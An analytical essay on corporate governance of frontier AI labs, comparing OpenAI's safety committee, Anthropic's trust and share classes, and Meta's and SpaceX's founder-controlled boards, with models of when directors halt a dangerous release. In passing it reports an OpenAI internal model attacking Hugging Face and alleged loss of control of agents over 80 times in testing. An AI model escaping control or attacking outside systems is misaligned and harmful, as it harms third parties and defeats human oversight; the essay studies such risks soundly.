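| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own rules for deciding when a model is safe | Complying with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice |
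| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers them | Mostly leaves them out |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with outside testers | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| A model that reaches a "critical" level of danger | OpenAI stops further development | Contains no such pledge |
| Penalty for breaking it | None specified in SB 53 | Up to $1 million for each violation |

A company might reasonably write a narrow document for regulators and follow a stricter one of its own. OpenAI's stricter document, the Preparedness Framework, has stayed in force, and the company cited it when it restricted work on Astra. But the law penalizes only violations of the narrower document. Where the two differ, as they do on internal models like the one that attacked Hugging Face, outsiders depend mainly on the SSC to hold OpenAI to the framework.

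The Preparedness Framework also did not specify safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level for hacking. OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier to update the framework, but it had not replaced the April 2025 version when Not For Private Gain wrote its September report. That version did not mention the SSC's power to halt releases.

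OpenAI described new protections for Astra, including isolated testing and more monitoring, and has since released Astra models. The protections may well be good, but if a company writes the standard while the model is waiting for release, outsiders can't tell whether it fitted the standard to the model. The SSC could have determined this, and an account of its review of Astra would be more informative than anything yet published about the committee's work.

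### The report, the lawsuit and the listing

OpenAI agreed to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first year ended in late October 2026, and no report seems to have appeared by early December. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain in the report what the SSC did about the July incident, what staff the committee has and how OpenAI defines a safety decision. The agreement doesn't require the report to cover any of this, so a report about charitable grants might satisfy it.

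In autumn 2026, California's attorney general sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own safety policies, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

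The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. If the state wins on the claim about misleading statements, companies could face penalties for breaking safety promises they had thought were voluntary. That would strengthen such promises whatever the directors believed, though it might also lead companies to promise less. The complaint quotes Christiano's warning about loss of control and attributes it to "current and former employees". OpenAI's lawyers may prefer its next safety-minded director to be less candid in public, which would make that director's beliefs harder to check.

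OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed confidential paperwork with the SEC in June 2026 without settling on a date (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August, its finance chief told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. With few exceptions, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to issue any other shares that carry votes for directors, so a listing need not weaken the Foundation's control. A listing might also help outsiders judge the SSC, because a prospectus would probably have to describe the contract behind the committee's approval right.

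## Anthropic: trustees who choose directors

A separate group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, do not manage it, and choose their own successors. At OpenAI, the people who can replace the business's directors are mostly those directors themselves.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders helped pick the first trustees. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that trustees serve one-year terms and vote on new trustees themselves. A chief executive who wanted a more obliging director in one of the trust's seats would therefore have to persuade a majority of the trustees, who do not work for the company. But trustees may choose new trustees or directors who hold the first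 trustees' convictions less strongly.

### A majority that took time to arrive

The trustees could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the increases depended on time and on how much money the company had raised. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, dates the last increase to November 2024.

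Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board only on 14 April 2026. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined that day, and the board now has seven seats. If Longterm Wiki's date is right, the trustees could have appointed a majority about seventeen months earlier but did not fill the seats.

The majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

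Suppose Anthropic had been the laboratory with the dangerous model that summer. With one board seat empty, the trust's three directors could have voted to block the release and the other three could have voted for it. Amodei would then have made the decision, however strongly the trust's directors felt.

| Director | Background | Who elected them before the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive | Common stockholders |
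| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president; chairs the board | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capitalist | Preferred stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former official in the Trump White House | The trust (loops infers this by elimination) |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The trust |
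| Vacant in early October 2026 | | The trust |

Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Narasimhan's company cannot sell a drug until regulators accept the evidence for it, and that experience seems useful for judging whether a model is ready. But none of Narasimhan, Liddell and Hastings has worked in AI safety research, and a committee of two may depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell it.

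### What each class of share controls

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed in October, calls the company's structure "novel" and sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
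| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters, including some decisions about the trust | No |

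The founders' extra votes are the first that Anthropic's leaders have had, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing more stock cannot dilute the Class F vote, and that a founder keeps a say in it even after giving away 98% of their shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders together own about a tenth of the company, and each has promised to give away 80% of their stake.

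The seven vote the Class F share by majority, so any four of them control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A stockholders. For instance, if Class A holders favoured a candidate by 60 to 40, the founders' 50.1% would also divide 60 to 40, and that candidate would win. The share lapses if the number of the seven remaining in the founders' company stays below three for 90 days.

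At Meta, Zuckerberg controls the votes and so can choose the whole board. Anthropic's founders can choose three of the seven directors, and the trust chooses the other four. Ordinary investors therefore have very little power over either group of directors. They could not threaten to elect directors who would release the laboratory's model, which removes one of the main ways shareholders undo a costly promise.

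The founders also help choose candidates. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee. According to KSL, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. Only the trust can fill its four board seats, but the trustees are outsiders with other jobs and may find it convenient to start from names the company has already gathered.

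Anthropic has also planned for the time after its founders. Once the Class F share lapses, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. If one of the three seats outside the trust's control came up each year, investors would need three annual elections to replace all of those directors, and would still be a minority. This would protect a costly promise if shareholders suddenly turned against it, but it would equally protect directors who had stopped caring about the promise.

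### What the trustees themselves can stop

Accounts of the trust's powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported four days before the filing that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. The newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

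Both could be right if the power to block covers only rare events. The charter requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. loops assumes this gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect. They could, for example, remove a director who favoured the transfer.

An ordinary product release does not obviously fall into this category. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. If management can release a model without asking the board, the directors can stop it only by learning about it in time and stepping in. By contrast, OpenAI's published agreement with California's attorney general explicitly lets the safety committee halt a release.

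### From AI safety to security and economics

The first five trustees, named in 2023, mostly came from AI safety, effective altruism and global health. Paul Christiano was an AI alignment researcher and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Zach Robinson led the American arm of Effective Ventures, which supports effective altruist projects. Jason Matheny ran the research institute RAND, Kanika Bahl ran the global health charity Evidence Action, and Neil "Buddy" Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

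By late October 2026, only Shah remained, as chair. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. The prospectus still describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four has made a career in that field.

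The trustees seem to have changed direction deliberately. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee, Anthropic quoted Shah praising his "exceptional background in law, governance, and international affairs" and calling AI a defining factor in geopolitical competition. Shah was talking about governments and national power, which is a different concern from losing control of a model.

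*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". On this reading, Anthropic has lost the safety screen that made the trust worth having. Outsiders can read Christiano's published estimates of catastrophe, but they have little evidence of how Bernanke would weigh a 2% chance of mass deaths against a six-month delay. Trustees without technical training may also struggle to tell whether a board candidate could spot a gap in a safety evaluation. They would probably ask an expert, and Anthropic's executives are the obvious choice.

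The other reading is that the trust has gained independence and standing. In 2023, OpenAI's directors lost partly because few people outside a small circle knew or trusted them, and critics could point to their links with effective altruism. Bernanke or Hastings would be much harder to dismiss as naive. Both have had full careers and do not need a seat, whereas an early-career safety researcher might need the founders' goodwill for the next job or grant.

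The first trustees were also closer to the founders' circle. Shah still has one connection to it, as a former managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded. Stubbs, by contrast, came from physics, where he helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. His scientific experience should help him interpret test results. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, quotes Daniela Amodei praising his record of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That quality is useful in a trustee who may have to contradict her, but her praise does not show who proposed him.

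Cuéllar's departure is harder to fit into the second reading. Kahn reports that he left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The trust's rules are meant to keep trustees from having a financial interest in the company, but a trustee who hopes for an executive job later has a reason to please management. Exchange rules on independence cover a director's employment over the previous three years, but not future employment. Nobody has shown that Cuéllar's hopes affected his conduct as a trustee. A waiting period of two or three years before a trustee could take a job at Anthropic would remove the doubt with little downside.

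Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people. If the newer trustees and directors decided to block a model, the decision would be more likely to last beyond the first week, because investors, staff and journalists would take them seriously. But outsiders have less reason than in 2023 to expect them to make such a decision.

### Who can end the trust

Fried and Reiter worry about guardians whom nobody can remove. They prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because it has a kill switch that would let a supermajority of stockholders end the trust's authority, a point Fortune also reports from their paper. The lawyers who helped design the trust described the stockholders' power to amend it as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees.

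The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the objection that if stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, the trustees may control nothing that stockholders care about. The post also noted that the trust agreement lets the company, and groups of long-standing stockholders with large enough holdings, enforce the trust. The trust is supposed to restrain these same parties, which have little reason to sue trustees for being too lenient.

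Anthropic had not published the agreement or the percentages. The post's writer could think of almost no reason for this except that the details would make the company look bad. That inference was too strong, because companies keep many contracts private out of habit or because their investors insist. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found voting thresholds in the company's charter and described the absence of anything bad as slight evidence in the company's favor.

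The thresholds turned out to be high. According to Longterm Wiki, from late 2025 a charter amendment affecting the trust needed either 85% of the voting power or a set of approvals that included 75% of the founders' voting common stock. Holders of just over 15% of the voting power could block the first route. If seven founders held equal amounts, any two could block the second, because the other five would hold only 71% of the founders' stock.

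Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026. According to loops, the new version gave other stockholders no way to override the trust and required the trust's consent to convert its special stock into ordinary shares. loops infers that the stockholders' power to override the trust must be in the trust agreement. In early October that agreement was still unpublished, as was a separate voting agreement that might require the trustees to appoint directors in particular ways.

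If stockholders can end the trust only with a large supermajority, the trustees are constrained but not powerless. For example, ten stockholders might each hold a tenth of the votes. The least patient would vote to end the trust if its decisions cost more than 2% of the company's value, the next if they cost more than 4%, and so on up to 20%. If a simple majority could end the trust, it would take six votes, so the trustees could impose a loss of up to 12%. If ending it required 85%, it would take nine votes, so they could impose a loss of up to 18%.

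The trustees in this example can enforce any promise that costs less than the limit. But a safety promise is most likely to be broken when it is most expensive to keep, which is also when a kill switch is most effective. Trustees who expect to reach the limit may also give in before anyone calls a vote, so outsiders would never learn that the threat had worked.

Fried's defence is still somewhat persuasive. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had no agreed way to remove the guardians, and the guardians' opponents resorted to new eligibility rules at Ben & Jerry's and a threatened mass resignation at OpenAI. Everyone can plan around a known threshold, which also gives investors a reason to put money into a company they do not control and trustees a reason to avoid fights unrelated to safety.

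### The switch changes hands

The listing changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders can do so with the employees' support, using the Class F and Class E votes. Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure is very difficult because several groups must agree to it. Public investors generally cannot affect the result of a stockholder vote.

This weakens Fried and Reiter's case for the kill switch. They wanted the people whose money the guardians might waste to act as a check. The founders own perhaps a tenth of the company, and most of that will go to charity, so they could tolerate losses that other investors would hate. Investors now have to rely on the founders and staff to stop a trust that overreaches.

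Earlier critics who thought the trust was powerless worried that Amazon, Google or an aggressive fund would collect enough votes to remove the trustees. Business partners now mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes, and the founders can outvote everybody else. The trust is therefore better protected from investors than before, but less well protected from the founders, including the chief executive, who wants the release in the case of the dangerous model.

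Employees could obstruct founders who wanted to dismantle the trust. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern about safety, and they might refuse to help after a public argument about a dangerous model. But OpenAI's staff took their chief executive's side in 2023, when they had no formal vote, and Anthropic's employees also own valuable shares. McCallum objects that delegation moves the motive to break a promise without removing it, and this objection applies to the founders and their staff together.

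A chief executive could reduce this danger by saying publicly, in advance, that he would accept the directors' decision to overrule or dismiss him and that staff should not campaign to reverse it. He could still break this promise, but employees would remember it, and he is hard to overrule largely because they are loyal to him.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

The Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test so far of how an expensive promise fares under this structure. In the original version, Anthropic pledged to pause if safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability.

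Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic instead committed to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. According to press accounts at the time, it would still delay development if it thought it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. A delay now depends on where the company's leaders think their rivals are, as well as on whether the safeguards are ready, which was the test under the old promise.

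The policy required the board to approve such changes in consultation with the trust. One director publicly defended this change with the remark about the mast, and the trustees made no public objection. They may have agreed with it, or objected privately and lost. At most three directors, less than a majority, owed their seats to the trust at the time. Still, the trustees had been entitled to appoint a majority for more than a year, and if they meant to protect the pledge, they would have had good reason to fill those seats before the change.

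A sincere person might have supported the change, so it cannot show that the trustees gave in to commercial pressure. Anthropic argued that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not followed with rules for everyone, and that stopping alone would not help while others continued. The anonymous blog *The Trust* adds that a hard ceiling had given the company an incentive to misreport how close it was to the limit. An engineer who knows that one bad score will halt all work for six months, for example, may well look for reasons to rerun the test.

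Outsiders nevertheless lost a promise they could check. Under the old wording, a journalist who learned that a model had reached the next level without the required safeguards could say that Anthropic had broken its word. Under the new wording, Anthropic's leaders can answer that the company was not in the lead. Even a board of deeply committed directors would have no clear promise to enforce.

### Would rivals undo one company's restraint?

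Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition, and it makes the same argument in its prospectus. It also tells investors there that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

In the earlier release example, a worried director switched to supporting release when there was a 60% chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway. Releasing the model would earn 1 and cause an expected harm of 2, so that director would support release at any chance above 50%.

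But that chance can depend on what the laboratory does. A laboratory that publicly refuses to release a dangerous model signals to rivals, regulators and customers that the danger is serious, and makes a rival who goes ahead look reckless. If the refusal lowered the chance from 60% to 45%, holding back would prevent 1.1 of expected harm, and the same director should vote to stop. A small change in a guess about how others will behave can reverse the decision, and the people guessing have a large financial stake in one answer.

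The argument also works for some dangers and fails for others. If criminals want a model that writes computer viruses, a rival's model may serve them just as well. But a careless rival does not make an accident during a company's own tests any less harmful. Suppose two companies each have a 2% chance of losing control of a model in a way that causes a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 4%, and if one company stops, it falls to 2%, even if the other continues. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident of this kind.

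Directors who accept the argument can also push one another to release. If the boards of two laboratories would both rather wait six months, but would hate to wait alone, each will release if it expects the other to, even if every director is terrified of the result. Choosing more frightened directors would not change this, but an agreement that both laboratories could verify might, so Anthropic's offer to slow down if others do makes sense. However, Anthropic gives up nothing until somebody accepts the offer, and until then outsiders cannot tell whether it would keep its side.

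Anthropic has long justified building dangerous technology by arguing that a careful company at the front can set an example and influence the rules. A director whom the trustees chose for agreeing with this mission will probably find the argument from competition persuasive, since the mission rests on a version of it. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader at some point behaves differently from the companies behind it, so a company that will never hold back alone has given up much of its reason for being in front.

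### Two decisions to hold back

Since dropping the pledge, Anthropic has limited the release of its Mythos model, and trustees reportedly had a part in that decision. If so, they have some influence over releases even without a formal power to approve them, presumably because executives wanted their advice or preferred to avoid a quarrel. That influence is worth something, but a chief executive who was unwilling to listen could release a model despite the trustees' objections.

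Anthropic's pause in November 2026 is more surprising, because it came only weeks after the company's prospectus played down unilateral slowing. Amodei urged governments at the same time to set rules for the whole industry, but no agreement bound Anthropic's rivals to stop too. The pause counts against the idea that Anthropic will always follow its competitors. Mowshowitz had already suspected that the prospectus understated the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

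The pause may still have cost Anthropic fairly little money, since it could go on selling its existing models. Because Amodei supported the pause, nobody learned whether the trust's directors could have forced it on him or could stop him from ending it early.

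## Boards that favour speed or the founder

Meta and SpaceX also build advanced AI, but neither has a body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee. At each company, one founder has enough votes to replace the directors. Several of those directors are longtime associates of their company's founder, and at least one has publicly argued that AI development should go faster.

No company is known to publish a test of whether its board candidates want AI built quickly, so outsiders have to infer a board's leaning from what its directors have said, whom they have worked with and what the board rewards. These clues can mislead, because a director who has backed the same founder for fifteen years may share his views on technology or may just have found him a good investment.

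### Meta

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) puts Mark Zuckerberg's voting power at 60.8%. All twelve directors stand for election every year. Holders of about 92% of the votes took part in the May shareholder meeting, according to Barchart (2026), and they rejected a slate of proposals from outside investors. The agenda included PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Zuckerberg held about two-thirds of the votes present, enough to defeat any proposal on his own.

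Nasdaq rules would let Meta do without a majority of independent directors, but its board counts eleven of its twelve members as independent. All eleven joined while Zuckerberg was chief executive, so all are co-opted as Coles and colleagues define the term. A committee of independent directors has sole authority to recommend candidates. Its chair, Peggy Alford, was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation, from 2017 to 2019. Two other directors, Patrick Collison and Charles Songhurst, first served on a Meta advisory group, where management could get to know them.

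Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and a director of Meta since 2008, has taken the clearest public position on the speed of AI development. In his 2023 essay *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he argued that slowing AI down would cost lives. Most of Meta's other directors have run technology or finance businesses, and it is hard to tell from their careers how they would handle a dangerous model.

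Two of Meta's board committees have some responsibility for AI risk. The audit and privacy committee oversees "product compliance", which covers generative AI along with cybersecurity and young users' wellbeing. Its three members also oversee the accounts, tax and the privacy programme. The board created the risk and strategy committee, which includes Andreessen, in June 2025. It advises on balancing growth against risk, and met twice that year. Meta does not list the power to block a model among either committee's main responsibilities.

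### SpaceX

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus, puts Musk's share of the votes after the sale at 82.4%. Holders of Class B shares, of which he owns about 92%, elect just over half of the directors by themselves. All shareholders vote together on the rest, so Musk's majority decides those seats too. Only Class B holders can remove him from the board or as its chair. Fortune (2026) reported that investors complained in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" Musk could be fired only if he voted against himself.

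| Director | Link to Musk or to AI |
|---|---|
| Gwynne Shotwell | SpaceX's president |
| Antonio Gracias | Director since 2010; on Tesla's board from 2007 to 2021; joined the boards of Musk's companies Neuralink and The Boring Company in May 2026 |
| Luke Nosek | Director since 2008; a co-founder of PayPal; sat on the board of the AI laboratory DeepMind before Google bought it |
| Steve Jurvetson | Director since 2009; on Tesla's board from 2009 to 2020 |
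| Ira Ehrenpreis | Also a current director of Tesla |
| Randy Glein | Attended board meetings as an observer from 2009; director since February 2026 |
| Roelof Botha | Joined in June 2026 |
| Donald Harrison | Google executive; director from 2015 to November 2026 |

*Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board* (Gibson, 2026) describes Botha as a long-time ally of Musk. Botha is formally independent, and the board also judges Nosek, Jurvetson, Ehrenpreis and Glein to be independent. Gracias is not on the board's list of independent directors, but he was due to join the committee that recommends directors. SpaceX can allow this because Musk controls the company. Fortune (2026) reports that some of the money from the share sale was to repay debt held by Gracias's investment firm, Valor.

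Harrison was unusual in working for one of xAI's competitors. He left SpaceX's board during reported talks about a merger with Tesla, and Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years* (2026) reports that he had no disagreement with the company.

The prospectus names two standing committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. Neither has AI safety among its listed duties, though the board may create other committees. Musk's pay shows the board's priorities more clearly. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he will receive a billion shares in stages if the company reaches a series of market values, the highest being $7.5 trillion, and also establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Another 302 million shares depend on market value and on building enormous data centres in space.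 Neither award has a condition about AI safety, and Musk can vote the shares before he earns them.

These facts suggest loyalty to Musk more than a shared wish for speed. Musk has not always favoured speed. He has warned about AI for years, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause.

### The best case for these boards

A founder who controls a company can keep an expensive promise even if investors object, just as he can keep funding a project they dislike. Meta attributed 18% of its 2025 costs, or about $21 billion, to Reality Labs, its loss-making headset and glasses division. Many investors have disliked that spending for years but have been unable to stop it. Zuckerberg could also impose a six-month safety delay despite their objections, and no bidder could buy the company to reverse it.

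Agreement also makes a board's decisions more likely to stand. If directors known for backing the founder stopped a release, staff and investors would find it hard to blame a hostile faction. Such directors may also hear bad news early, as friendly boards seem to. And a small group whose members trust one another can act fast, which would help if a model already in use had to be withdrawn within hours.

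In the earlier illustration, an unscreened board had a 0.36 chance of enforcing a safety promise, and a board screened for safety beliefs had a 0.23 chance. Suppose a founder's board has a 0.9 chance of being informed and a 0.95 chance that its decision holds. It would then match the screened board if it had only a 0.27 chance of being willing to enforce the promise, and the unscreened board if that chance were 0.42.

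However, the 0.95 assumes that the founder agrees with the decision. If Musk wanted a release and his directors voted against it, he could replace most of them, and the figure might be nearer 0.1. If the chance that the board is informed is 0.9, even a board certain to vote for a halt would then have only a 9% chance of stopping the release. The promise therefore depends largely on the founder's willingness to keep it.

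Directors who favour speed may also notice a cost that frightened directors overlook. The earlier release rule compared harm to outsiders with the company's revenue, but a delay can hurt outsiders too, for instance by holding up a medical discovery. If B is what outsiders lose through the delay, a director should vote to stop when

w·p·D > V + w·B.

As before, w is the weight the director gives to outsiders, p the chance of disaster, D its size and V the revenue from release. B is what outsiders lose if the release is delayed by six months. If w = 1, pD = 2 and V = 1, the director should release the model now if B is greater than 1. Andreessen in effect argues that B is very large. But B should include only what people lose during those six months, because most of the benefits would still arrive later, whereas some disasters would be permanent.

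Investors have some reason to like founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with the most promising companies may be able to demand more votes, so the extra votes may not have caused the higher returns. High returns also aren't evidence that a company treats people outside it well.

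### What their promises rest on

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta, xAI and fourteen other companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models before a summit in Paris the following February. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework about a week before the Paris meeting. xAI produced a draft that month and said a revised version would follow within three months, but published it in August 2025, about three months late.

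Founders controlled both Meta and xAI, so founder control alone cannot explain the difference in punctuality. xAI was late even though Musk had warned about AI. It was still separate from SpaceX then, so the delay is evidence of how Musk's managers treated a promise, but weak evidence about the present board. Meta's punctuality is also weak evidence, because a company gives up far less by publishing a document than by withholding a model.

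Both frameworks are policies that the companies can rewrite. In its proxy statement, Meta cautions that its reports may contain "aspirational goals that are not intended to be promises or guarantees". Many companies' lawyers insert similar wording, but outsiders can still use it to judge how much legal weight to expect such goals to carry.

Meta's privacy commitments have firmer backing, in the form of a regulator's order. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, that it had broken an earlier privacy order. The FTC's 2019 order still affects who may sit on the board's audit and privacy committee, and it requires an outside assessor to review Meta's privacy practices every two years. When Meta reorganised its committees in 2025, it still had to meet those requirements. The earlier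 order did not prevent the alleged violations, so legal force does not guarantee compliance, but the FTC could impose a penalty without first persuading Zuckerberg's directors.

The closest equivalent for AI frameworks is California's SB 53, which sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $1 million every three minutes.

### Why a surprising vote says more

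A director whom the founder can replace is in practice an adviser to the founder. In 1985, the political scientist Randall Calvert studied how a rational person should use imperfect advice. He found that it can make sense to consult advisers biased towards one's own view, even if their advice is no easier to get or better informed. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) explains that when a biased adviser unexpectedly recommends against their bias, they give a warning that a neutral adviser cannot.

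An invented example shows why. An outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A speed-minded director votes to halt 5% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones, while a cautious director votes to halt 50% of safe models and 95% of dangerous ones. After the speed-minded director votes to halt, the chance of danger is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 = 57%.

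The same calculation for the cautious director gives 0.095 / 0.545, or 17%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| | Speed-minded director | Cautious director |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models halted | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Safe models halted | 45 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Chance of danger after a vote to halt | 57% | 17% |
| Chance of danger after a vote to release | 4.5% | 1.1% |

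Suppose a founder will stop a release only if the chance of danger exceeds 30%. The speed-minded director's warning can change the founder's mind, but the cautious director's cannot, because the chance stays below 30% even after the cautious director objects. A founder who would stop at 2% would find the cautious director more useful, because that director's approval lowers the estimated chance of danger to 1.1%. On these figures, a warning from Andreessen would do more to move a Zuckerberg eager to release than the same warning from someone who has spent a career worrying about AI.

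The calculation works only if outsiders know which way the director leans. If they thought a director was equally likely to be speed-minded or cautious, a vote to halt would raise their estimate of the chance of danger to just 24%. Andreessen made his leaning public in his manifesto, so any future vote he casts for caution would be more informative.

A halt is also weaker evidence of danger if the director has other reasons to want one. If commercial motives led the speed-minded director to stop 10% of safe models instead of 5%, the probability that a halted model is dangerous would fall from 57% to 40%. Musk's signature on the 2023 letter had this problem, because he founded xAI the same year and a pause would have held back the rivals he was trying to catch.

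### Nixon in China

Economists have studied the same effect in politics. US President Richard Nixon, who had long opposed communism, visited communist China in 1972 and began to repair relations. If a president with a softer reputation had made the same trip, critics might have called him weak.

Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, model a government that knows more than voters about how a policy will work out. Voters are also unsure of the government's ideology, so they cannot tell whether it proposes a policy because the facts support it or because it always wanted it. They therefore judge the policy together with whoever proposes it, and under some conditions a government gains more support the less typical its proposal is.

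At an AI company, the staff and investors are in the voters' position. They have not seen the evidence, and they may suspect safety-minded directors of wanting a halt whatever it shows. If directors known for favouring speed order the halt, staff and investors have better reason to think the evidence was worrying, so the halt is less likely to be reversed. OpenAI's 2023 board might have kept the support of more staff if nobody could have linked its members to effective altruism, though Microsoft would still have offered them jobs.

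Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish issues that depend on information from issues that depend on values, on which people may never agree. The politician knows which kind an issue is, but voters do not. A right-wing president who adopts a left-wing policy can persuade voters that the issue depends on information. Likewise, a vote to halt by a director who favours speed could persuade colleagues that the vote is based on test results rather than a different attitude to risk.

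### The cost of a persuasive warning

The working paper *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1997) found that policy reversals tend to follow extreme and unlikely circumstances, and so are infrequent. To apply a simple version of this to a safety board, suppose the evidence of danger varies between models along a bell curve. A cautious director votes to halt a model when the evidence is at least one standard deviation above average, and a speed-minded director when it is at least two. When the speed-minded director votes to halt, the evidence is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the cautious director. But the speed-minded director votes to halt only 2.3% of models, while the cautious director votes to halt 16%.

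In the 1,000-model example, the speed-minded director lets through 40 dangerous models. The cautious director lets through 5, but also blocks 405 more safe ones. If the cautious director had the final say, the extra caution would be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model was more than about twelve times as bad as blocking a safe one (405 divided by 35). Releasing a model that might cause mass deaths is surely much worse than that. A cautious director is therefore a better choice to hold the veto, even though a speed-minded one is better at persuading a reluctant founder.

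A board with one director of each kind would give outsiders more information. If the two judged independently and both voted to halt, outsiders' estimate of the chance of danger would rise to 72%. If only the cautious director voted to halt, the estimate would fall slightly, to 8%, because the other director's approval would outweigh the warning. Real directors read the same reports and talk to each other, so their votes would be less informative than in this example.

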